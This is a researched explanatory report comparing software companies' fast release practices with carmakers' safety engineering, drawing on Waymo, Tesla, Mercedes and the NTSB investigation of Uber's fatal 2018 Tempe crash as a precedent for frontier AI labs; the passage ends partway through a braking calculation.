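# Fast software release and road safety: the record of self-driving car companies and what it shows about frontier AI labs

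## How software is released and how cars are regulated

Self-driving cars draw on two industries, software and carmaking, that release products differently. Software companies release early, update often and find many of their faults through use. These habits, or software velocity norms, suit products whose faults are easy to reverse. Carmakers have traditionally identified hazards and tested against them before selling a car, because a car is safety-critical, meaning that its failure can kill or seriously injure people. Over the past decade or so, a handful of companies have applied some mixture of the two approaches to self-driving cars on public roads, leaving a long public record of the results. Frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, also release in the software manner, and their models are now used in work where a mistake can hurt someone. The record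 of self-driving cars is therefore an obvious precedent for these labs, though how well it applies is debatable.

### How software companies release

Facebook's saying "Move fast and break things" is the best-known statement of the software attitude. In *Facebook IPO*, his letter to prospective investors, Mark Zuckerberg (2012) explained that a company that never breaks anything is probably not moving fast enough. Facebook also displayed the words "Done is better than perfect" on its walls and had a testing system that could try out thousands of versions of the site at once.

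The engineering practice behind the slogans is continuous deployment. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes how it worked at Facebook and at OANDA, a currency-trading firm in Toronto. A developer writes a small change, runs automated tests on it and has colleagues review the code. The developer then largely decides when to release the change, and automated tools install it. Companies that work this way release tens to thousands of changes a day.

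Software companies seldom release a change to everybody at once. In a staged rollout, the company sends the change to perhaps 1% of customers, watches for problems, and then gradually raises the share to 100% or cuts it back to zero. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* says that changes to its website go first to employees, then to 2% of live traffic, and then to all of it. This happens within a few hours, and there is an emergency stop button. Engineers can also install a feature switched off, turn it on later, and turn it off again if it causes problems.

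Beta testing means giving unfinished software to real users and learning from what goes wrong. Facebook offered daily test versions of its mobile apps to users, including about a million on Android phones. OANDA, a trading firm, used a lower-risk method, a demonstration system on which real clients traded virtual money. Over-the-air updates, software changes sent to a device remotely, let companies use these methods on phones and later in cars.

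Releasing software quickly makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo. In its shareholder letter for 2024, Amazon distinguishes "two-way door" decisions, which can be reversed with few consequences, from "one-way door" decisions, which are hard or impossible to reverse. It wants staff to make two-way door decisions quickly and one-way door decisions methodically, and it says the vast majority of decisions its product teams face are two-way doors.

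Some evidence suggests that releasing software quickly need not ruin its quality. Between 2008 and 2014 Facebook's development staff grew about twentyfold, and Savor and colleagues plotted the company's recorded failures against its monthly number of deployments. On their trend line, 2,500 extra deployments in a month were associated with about one extra critical failure. Minor failures rose much faster, by about one for every 160 extra deployments. They could also make a rare comparison with slower release, because OANDA supplied its trading software to several large banks that refused continuous updates. At the banks, bugs that irritated clients went unfixed for months. Each release bundled thousands of changes, so engineers had trouble finding which one had caused a failure.

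Several of these researchers worked at the two firms. Facebook classed a failure as "critical" if it needed urgent attention, a much lower threshold than causing an injury. Savor and colleagues list unsuitability for safety-critical software among the drawbacks that people often raise, but they don't say whether the objection is right.

Almost every step of a software release is more complicated when the software drives a car. A company can withdraw faulty driving code about as easily as a faulty web page, but this does not help anyone the car has already hit. Sending an update to 1% of cars exposes fewer people, but they include cyclists and other drivers who never agreed to take part in a test. Faults are also harder to detect. A broken web page shows up within minutes among 2% of Facebook's users, whereas a driving fault that kills once in many millions of miles may not show up in a small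 fleet at all.

Other methods, such as shadow testing, transfer better to cars. In shadow testing, new code runs on a copy of live user requests, and engineers compare its output with the old code's, which is all that users see. Driving software can likewise run in the background while a person drives, and engineers can compare its choices with the driver's.

### How carmakers develop a model

Established carmakers have historically redesigned a vehicle about once every five years, and a pickup truck once a decade, according to Reuters' *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*. Engineers settle the design, then build and test prototypes, and the factory makes much the same car for years. According to S&P Global, an engineering change that comes too late has traditionally waited for the mid-life facelift or the next generation.

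Much of the time goes on physical testing. China Daily's *'Fast-track' NEVs face tighter grip over safety flaws* (2026) says a new model typically has to pass tests of braking, steering, handling, ride and power, followed by trials in high heat, at high altitude and in extreme cold. Zhu Xichan, a professor of automotive engineering at Tongji University in Shanghai, told the newspaper that full road testing takes "two winters and two summers". Even a minor alteration needs one winter and one summer, plus 30,000 kilometres on real roads. Rust and leaking air suspension appear only after a car has been exposed to the weather and driven long distances, so this testing cannot be rushed.

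That cycle is no longer universal. Chinese makers now take about two years to develop a car, compared with roughly three to five at established Western firms, and Carscoops' *Chinese Brands Got So Fast At Developing New Cars* (2026) reports industry forecasts of 18 months. In response, Chinese regulators have drafted stricter testing rules. Yicai Global's *China Drafts Tighter Innovative Design, R&D Testing Rules for Cars* (2026) describes the October 2026 draft, which would require makers of cars with innovative designs to submit real-world test results and let them substitute simulation only where it is no less effective. Li Fenggang, the general manager of Beijing Hyundai, complained that some brands skip tests and leave their customers to serve as "test drivers". Critics of self-driving companies make nearly the same complaint, but Li's applies to whole cars, including door handles and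 bodywork, so haste is evidently not limited to software developers.

Self-driving companies cannot safely adopt the five-year freeze either. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser to the federal vehicle regulator, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that developers must update driving models constantly because streets fill with new kinds of vehicles, roadworks and traffic patterns. Her example is a Cruise robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise said a faulty model had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended.

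### Levels of automation and the person who watches

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary document from an association of engineers. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and most disputes about road safety concern two of them.

Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, are usually sold as driver assistance. They steer and control speed, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops paying attention still has the driver's role, so the system is still Level 2.

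At Level 4 the system performs the whole driving task within set limits, without needing a person ready to take over. If something fails, it has to bring the car to a safe condition by itself. Waymo's driverless taxis work this way. At Level 3 the system drives but may ask a person to take over. SAE uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for hardware and software at Levels 3 to 5.

A level of driving automation describes what the driver and the system are each supposed to do. It doesn't measure how well the system does its part, so a Level 4 system can still be poor.

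The "set limits" are called the system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developer designed it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives the examples of one feature for traffic jams on freeways and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. An ODD lets a developer start small. But a company can also take on considerable new risk with little new code by expanding the ODD of existing software to faster roads or heavier rain.

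Companies normally test a Level 4 system with a safety operator aboard before letting it drive alone. The operator is a trained employee who watches the vehicle and takes over when needed. The job resembles that of a Level 2 driver, and people in both roles are prone to automation complacency, which means they pay less attention when the machine they monitor rarely fails. A person who has to correct the steering every few minutes stays alert, but after three uneventful weeks may be looking at a phone. Gradual improvement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because updates that remove faults may also make the human backup less attentive.

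### Who may do what in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards for vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. In a recall, the manufacturer must notify owners of a safety defect, or of a failure to meet a standard, and remedy it. The remedy may be an over-the-air update, which doesn't require a visit to a garage. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the duty extends to equipment for which no federal standard exists. The agency can therefore act against a dangerous driving automation feature without first writing a rule about it, though it generally acts after the feature is on the road.

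The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on roads, railways, water and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot compel anyone to make them, so its influence depends on the quality of its investigations and on publicity. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the NTSB (2019) wrote to NHTSA, the governor of Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials and Uber. It urged each to act and added that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days".

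States decide who may drive on their roads, and California, where much of the industry tests, splits the decision between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (the California DMV) issues and can suspend permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and deployment, meaning use by the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge fares. A company that wants to sell driverless rides in San Francisco therefore needs permission from both. The DMV's permits cover only Levels 3 to 5, so a carmaker can release Level 2 software to customers without one.

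No federal body approves a car before it goes on sale. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal standards and must by law exercise "reasonable care" in doing so. The European Union and many other jurisdictions use type approval instead, under which an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. The American Automotive Policy Council, a trade body for US carmakers, calls self-certification "trust-but verify" and type approval "verify-but-trust". NHTSA has run compliance tests since 1968, but it can test vehicles only against standards that exist. ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, from a European road safety group, lists EU rules for both assisted and automated driving but no US rules for either. Speed was part of the purpose of the US system, and NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor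 Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) lists bringing new technology to market quickly as one advantage of self-certification. Older carmakers are known for caution, which owes more to lawsuits, recalls and habit than to any federal check before sale.

### The companies

Uber, the ride-hailing company, set up a self-driving unit in Pittsburgh in 2015. It later named the unit the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) and agreed to sell it to the start-up Aurora in December 2020. The unit tested converted Volvos with safety operators aboard, and one of these cars struck the pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018.

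Cruise began in San Francisco in 2013, and General Motors bought it in 2016. Cruise ran driverless taxis until the autumn of 2023, when a crash in San Francisco led to a dispute over what the company had told regulators. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Tesla was founded in 2003 and has been publicly traded since 2010. It sells cars with two Level 2 products, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and updates the software over the air. It began releasing a beta of Full Self-Driving to selected customers in 2020 and opened a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025.

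Waymo started inside Google in 2009 and became a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2016. It runs a driverless taxi service, which it opened to the general public in the Phoenix area in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities.

Ford (founded in 1903) and General Motors (1908), both publicly traded, are the older automakers that matter most for comparison. They sell hands-free Level 2 systems, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise, for use on highways the companies have mapped. General Motors also owned Cruise, one of the new software firms, so the two groups overlap.

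### Speed or omission

After several years of successful continuous deployment, OANDA suffered a failure that cost it a significant amount of money within seconds. Senior management blamed the pace of releases, and its first reaction was to add layers of hierarchy, more approvals and a separate testing team. According to Savor and colleagues, an inquiry then found that automated tests had correctly identified the bug, but staff had disregarded the warnings because the tests produced so many false alarms. The firm eventually renewed its work on automated testing and made the test results part of every release decision.

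The same two explanations are possible for cars, where more is at stake. Frequent releases may themselves cause the harm, because a company that changes its driving software every few weeks may never learn how any one version behaves. In that case, it should release more slowly. Or the harm may come from particular omissions that the rush encouraged, such as a hazard that nobody analysed or an operator whom nobody supervised. A company could then fix those omissions and keep updating as often as it liked. Cummings sees the two as connected, since she expects companies to cut corners to reach the market quickly unless regulation and industry standards stop them. The most informative cases are those in which a company released quickly but did the checks, or released slowly and still skipped them.

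## The written safety processes of automakers, Waymo and Tesla

Carmakers and self-driving companies have published a good deal about how they decide that a vehicle is safe. Automakers work from engineering standards, Waymo has described its own approval process in several papers, and Tesla has made its case mainly to European regulators. These documents record what an organisation said it would do. They differ most on how far a company may rely on a human driver to catch the system's mistakes.

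### ISO 26262 step by step

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which means finding hazards caused by malfunctions and reducing their risk to an acceptable level. It covers electrical and electronic systems, and US law doesn't require anyone to follow it. Under the 2018 edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, engineers define the system, then analyse its hazards.

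*Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), a government study by Brewer, Becker and colleagues, is a worked example of the standard's early steps. It covers a system that steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. The team defined the system's boundary, listed its functions, and asked how each might go wrong, using prompts such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". They kept the failures that could endanger the whole vehicle and identified five hazards: too little steering, too much steering, an unexpected shutdown, a faulty handover between driver and system, and interference with the car's other systems.

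Engineers next rate each hazard in a range of driving situations, of which the lane-centering study used 48. There are three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive, or death).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and has nothing to do with how likely the fault is.
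- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It measures how well the driver, or anyone else involved, could avoid the harm by reacting in time.

The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). The table below shows the standard's levels for the worst severity, S3.

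| Exposure | C1 (simple to control) | C2 (normally controllable) | C3 (hard or impossible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | B | C | D |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E1 | QM | QM | A |

If the lane-centering system shuts down without warning on a motorway bend, the crash could kill someone (S3), and people often drive on motorways (E4). The hazard is ASIL D if the driver can do little about it (C3). The rating falls to C if most drivers could recover (C2) and to B if recovery is simple (C1), even though the crash would be just as deadly. In effect, the table adds up the three class numbers, and a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. One step of controllability therefore counts as much as one step of severity.

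This gives a company a strong reason to assume an attentive driver. Brewer and colleagues rated an unexpected shutdown of a Level 2 system ASIL B if the driver was engaged and ASIL D if the driver had stopped watching. The ratings for three of the other four hazards changed in the same way. They rated the fourth, excessive steering, ASIL D in both cases, presumably because a hard swerve leaves even an alert driver little time to react.

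They treated the inattentive driver as foreseeable misuse, and had evidence for doing so. In simulator experiments, less than an hour of automated driving delayed drivers' braking by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. Other research suggested that a driver may need around 10 seconds to refocus on the road. A car at 70 mph travels more than 300 metres in that time.

Engineers then set a safety goal for each hazard, such as preventing unexpected loss of lane centering. The goal has the same ASIL as the hazard. They break the goals down into requirements for particular components, design the system to meet them and test whether it does. A higher ASIL requires more rigorous work at each of these stages and can also change the hardware needed. A faulty system can warn an engaged driver and switch itself off, but if the driver isn't engaged, it may have to keep steering after the fault, which requires spare sensors,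 controllers, motors and power supplies.

### Why learned perception strains this method

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a sensor losing power or a chip corrupting a number. But a neural network trained on examples to recognise pedestrians can miss one while every component works as designed. Nothing was broken either when a Cruise taxi misjudged an articulated bus in 2023. Engineers also can't read through a trained network to confirm that it meets a requirement like "detect pedestrians", as they might with hand-written code. They can only test it on many examples and measure how often it fails, and the car will eventually meet a situation on the street that they didn't think of. *Risk Management Core* (2023) states that a system that drives in open traffic carries some risk even when it behaves exactly as specified.

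ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills this gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios and use simulation, test tracks and road driving to look for unknown ones. Since they can never show that they have found them all, they also need an acceptance criterion, which states how much remaining risk is tolerable.

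A common criterion is a positive risk balance, which means that switching the system on reduces risk on average. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) expresses it as an inequality that must hold at each level of injury:

*k* × (injury rate with the system driving) < (injury rate with human drivers)

A factor *k* above 1 builds in a margin. The framework leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The result depends heavily on such exclusions and on which human drivers the company chooses for comparison, since the average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. European and UN rules for automated driving also use human performance as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), although the UN regulation doesn't tie the comparison to the conditions in which the system will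 operate.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Frontier AI labs have since borrowed the term. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate. The developer chooses the evidence and has to defend the choice in writing, so a reviewer can look for gaps. The obvious weakness is that the company writes the case for its own product.

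### How Waymo approves a release

*Building a credible case for safety* (2023), by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, sets out Waymo's approach to safety cases. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, all Waymo employees, is more practical and lists the twelve criteria the company uses to review a new release.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
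| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design shortcomings and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and the harm that could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a reference driver when other road users create a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, against a human benchmark |
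| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, each judged by its worst plausible outcome |
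| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Problems in the working fleet, and whether to suspend service |

The list covers hazards from malfunctions and from the shortcomings of a system that works as built. Waymo's reference driver for collision avoidance is a model of an unimpaired person already looking at the danger, which is a harder standard than the average motorist. To predict collision risk, the company combines real collisions with simulated ones, including simulations of how near misses might have ended.

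The owner of each method reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves guidance on the targets, which Waymo fixes before each evaluation begins, so nobody should be able to loosen them after seeing the results.

The board sets limits when it approves a release. It can exclude some driving conditions, such as denser fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, divide the miles among cities according to how well Waymo knows each one, and phase the release across the fleet. Facebook stages changes to its website in much the same way, but Waymo conducts a formal review first and limits its risk by capping mileage.

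Outsiders can check little of this. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets because, they say, industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Without the numbers, a reader can't tell a demanding review from a lenient one. The board weighs all twelve criteria together, and none formally outranks the others. That leaves room for good judgement, but the board could also approve a release despite a bad result. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked entire deployments, though they don't describe any. To reduce bias, certified safety experts who had not developed or run the review methods wrote Waymo's safety case and another reviewer checked it, but they were all internal.

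Waymo removed its safety operators in stages. It made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), and later began regular driverless operation in the Phoenix area. In an application to operate driverless vehicles, Waymo described nearly ten years of prior work, including 5 million miles on public roads, over a billion simulated miles a year and thousands of tests. In 2020, its total on public roads had passed 20 million miles, most of them with operators aboard.

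Far more driving now takes place in simulation than on the road. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explained that replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the simulated car does. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which the other cars respond to the simulated car. A separate AI system, the Critic, looks for bad driving in simulated and real miles and passes the hardest cases to engineers.

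The same post describes an independent validation layer aboard the car that checks the path proposed by the main driving system against physical limits and traffic laws. If the path would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo added it because engineers have trouble understanding how a pure end-to-end system reaches its decisions. Such a system is a single network that turns raw camera images into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that these systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale.

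A second check helps most when the two systems fail in different ways. If both rely on the same sensor readings and those readings miss a pedestrian, the validation layer will approve a path through that person. Waymo doesn't explain in the post how much the two systems share. The validation layer also uses AI, so some of the difficulty of inspecting a learned system remains.

### Tesla's customers as supervisors

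Tesla sells its Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, to customers, who supervise it. Their cars send driving data back to Tesla, which uses it to train the next version and then sends that version out over the air. Tesla is also expanding its own test fleet but relies primarily on customers, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026).

Tesla's customers test FSD over more miles than any company could cover with paid test drivers. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that by late April 2026 customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD on, and that the total soon passed 10 billion. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in January that safe unsupervised driving would need 10 billion miles of data.

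The total combines miles driven by many different versions of the software, which makes it less informative than it looks. Fortune (2025) reports that during 2024 Tesla replaced hand-written driving rules with an end-to-end network, first for city streets and then, at the end of September, for highways. Miles driven under the old rules may have supplied useful training data, but they are little evidence of how the network behaves. Waymo has the same problem whenever it changes its software, and its stated policy is to count data from earlier releases only where the behavior of those releases is still relevant.

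Tesla's cars perceive the road through eight cameras, without the lidar (laser ranging) and radar that Waymo also uses. Musk has long argued that people drive by sight, so good cameras and a good enough neural network should suffice. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car, which is how Tesla built such a large fleet. Thirumalai replies that Waymo's models perceived the road far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any removed, and that no amount of AI can make up for something the sensors didn't detect.

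Tesla gives its fullest account of why its approach is safe in *Article 39*, an online dashboard supporting its request for exemptions from European rules on driver assistance. The dashboard is advocacy, published during what Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) calls a pressure campaign. Tesla argues that safety comes from the car and driver together. A cabin camera and other sensors check that the driver is attentive, warnings escalate if not, and the car slows to a stop if the driver never responds. Tesla also counts its driver education and the limits on the system as safety measures. It says FSD should not be judged by its manoeuvres alone, because the car and driver together can be safer than manual driving even where the software is imperfect.

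Tesla's evidence is mostly statistical. The company reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that it cannot adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use FSD when driving is easier. In Europe, its engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to FSD. This is weak evidence that FSD is safe, because the average US driver has a major collision only every 660,000 miles, according to a Tesla estimate quoted by The Next Web, and so would expect about one over that distance.

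One exemption Tesla wants would let FSD start manoeuvres such as lane changes even when the monitoring system has found the driver inattentive. Tesla says in support that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a monitoring warning, but that is still about 13 million lane changes. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Tesla's argument, which relies on an attentive driver to keep what ISO 26262 calls controllability high.

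Tesla says it seeks exemptions because its network chooses a path by continuously weighing probabilities, an approach the company calls incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". A similar concern, that older methods work poorly for learned systems, led engineers to write ISO 21448. Tesla offers regulators fleet statistics in place of compliance with some of the rules.

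### Mercedes-Benz and Level 3

Mercedes-Benz took a third approach with Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States, which arrived in 2023 on the S-Class and EQS sedans. Drivers could take their eyes off the road, but WardsAuto reports that the system worked only in California and Nevada and only up to 40 mph, which in practice limited it to traffic jams. Germany later allowed 95 km/h (59 mph), according to Carscoops.

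Mercedes also released changes the traditional way. When it improved Drive Pilot's availability around some construction zones in June 2025, it notified owners by letter and had dealers install the software (Mercedes-Benz USA, 2025).

Mercedes then left Drive Pilot out of the 2026 S-Class. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. Mercedes cited the difficulty of certifying Level 3 state by state and doubts about its value to customers. Drive Pilot's replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, handles city streets as well as highways but leaves the driver responsible. Mercedes calls it "Level 2++", a category that SAE doesn't recognise.

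The hardware supports the lane-centering ratings. According to WardsAuto, the new system lacks the backups that would keep it working after a failure, and raising it to Level 3 would mainly mean duplicating the steering, braking and power supply. Mercedes could leave out those parts because the driver is once again the backup. So a more capable product can be cheaper to make safe on paper than a traffic-jam system that lets the driver look away.

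As of November 2026, Mercedes planned to begin early access in December with selected owners in California and to offer the system across the rest of the country in spring 2027, according to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. The early-access programme looks much like a software company's beta test. At higher levels of automation, Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and testing a Level 4 taxi in Abu Dhabi.

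### Can driver assistance grow into self-driving?

Mercedes and Tesla intend to develop their driver assistance into systems that need no driver. Waymo calls this a "false summit". In its view, only a purpose-built system can safely reach Level 4, and that system matures only by driving with nobody in the car. Supervised driving conceals problems because people resolve odd situations without noticing. When a driver brakes early for a cyclist, for instance, the company never learns what the software would have done a second later.

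Tesla comes closest to replying in *Article 39*, which it wrote for regulators. It points out that an SAE level indicates who is responsible, not how capable the system is, so a Level 2 system could drive as well as a Level 4 one.

Tesla is right about the definition, but Waymo's objection is mainly about evidence. A Level 2 system might well be good enough to drive alone, but billions of supervised miles would not establish that, because a person was always ready to step in. Waymo itself drove millions of miles with operators aboard before it removed them, so it must see some value in supervised miles. It also has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios observes that the standards Waymo recommends favor the company with the longest head start.

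Tesla's driverless service offers some support to each side. The company runs cars with no one supervising from inside, using technology that grew out of driver assistance, which is some evidence against Waymo's argument. But it does so within narrow limits. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the service operates in six metropolitan areas, mostly in small parts of each, keeps to low-speed routes and largely avoids highways. Cars in the Bay Area still carry a safety driver. Tesla now expects customers' own cars to drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, at first only inside those zones as part of its taxi fleet.

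For now, Tesla is expanding one small area at a time, much as Waymo did. But Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its AI work, expects it to eventually open entire states at once, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. In December 2026 Musk said he was "99% confident" that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth the following year (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). His forecasts have a poor record. He has promised buyers the feature since 2016, and in April 2026 he admitted that the computer in roughly four million Teslas isn't capable of it.

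### Whether anyone followed the process

None of these documents can prove that staff followed the process it describes. A company can design a good review and then rush it, or rate a hazard as easy to control because a worse rating would be expensive. Regulators rarely check beforehand, and the US Department of Transportation has only "encouraged" developers to address twelve elements of safe design. Waymo addressed them in *On The Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017) and again in its *Safety Report* (2020). The absence of a document is easier to interpret, as with Uber ATG, which had no safety plan when its car killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

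A lawsuit against Tesla shows how practice may differ from a written account. Javier Medrano, a former manager who oversaw FSD testing in Houston, alleges "severe, systemic safety oversight defects" (Richman, 2026, *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*). He also accuses Tesla of overextending the operators who watched its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*). Tesla fired Medrano, and his claims may be wrong. Checking them would require shift rosters, vehicle logs and internal messages, which companies seldom release until a court or a crash investigator demands them.

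## The federal investigation of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She is believed to be the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving vehicle. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on records that companies rarely publish, including sensor logs, video of the safety operator and personnel files. The report can explain how Uber's safeguards failed that night, but a study of one crash cannot show how often such cars crash or whether Uber's rivals were better run. Uber and Volvo, which built the car, took part in the investigation and supplied much of the data. The NTSB could check some of that data because the two companies' systems had recorded the car's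 movements separately.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's lidar, radar and cameras. It was travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone, with one operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

After detecting an object, Uber's software classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's own recent movement. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and began its prediction again without them.

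| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
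| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road the whole time, but before the last 1.2 seconds, none of the software's predictions put her in the car's path for long enough to matter. Each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object with no history, and therefore as stationary. If the classification lasted a moment longer, the software assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or a cyclist and would travel along the next lane.

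The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Uber had not designed it to assign a goal, such as reaching the other side, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The car recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. The problem was its design, the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 later addressed. Uber's engineers could have foreseen it. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash.

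### One second of action suppression

Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 m/s³. When the system detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system would check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator would take over. The system did not warn the operator when the second began.

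Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms. The worry was reasonable, because a system still in development will sometimes detect an obstacle that isn't there, and a car that brakes violently for no reason is dangerous. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25, if any, followed needless braking.

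If the danger remained after one second, the system calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, so, perversely, it did least in the worst emergencies. It would not brake hard merely to soften an impact, because Uber relied on the operator to handle true emergencies. This rule probably also reflected Uber's distrust of the software's judgement, since a system that could detect an obstacle that wasn't there could also wrongly predict an unavoidable crash.

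Removing the one-second delay, which has attracted most of the attention, would not have been enough to prevent the crash. When the delay began, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was already too close to stop within Uber's braking limits. The rule against braking to soften an impact would still have applied, and the only change would have been an alarm one second earlier.

The speeds that the NTSB published allow a rough calculation of what hard braking could have achieved. (The result is not an NTSB finding.) At 1.2 seconds the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and its later speeds imply that it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. With constant braking at 7 m/s² from there:

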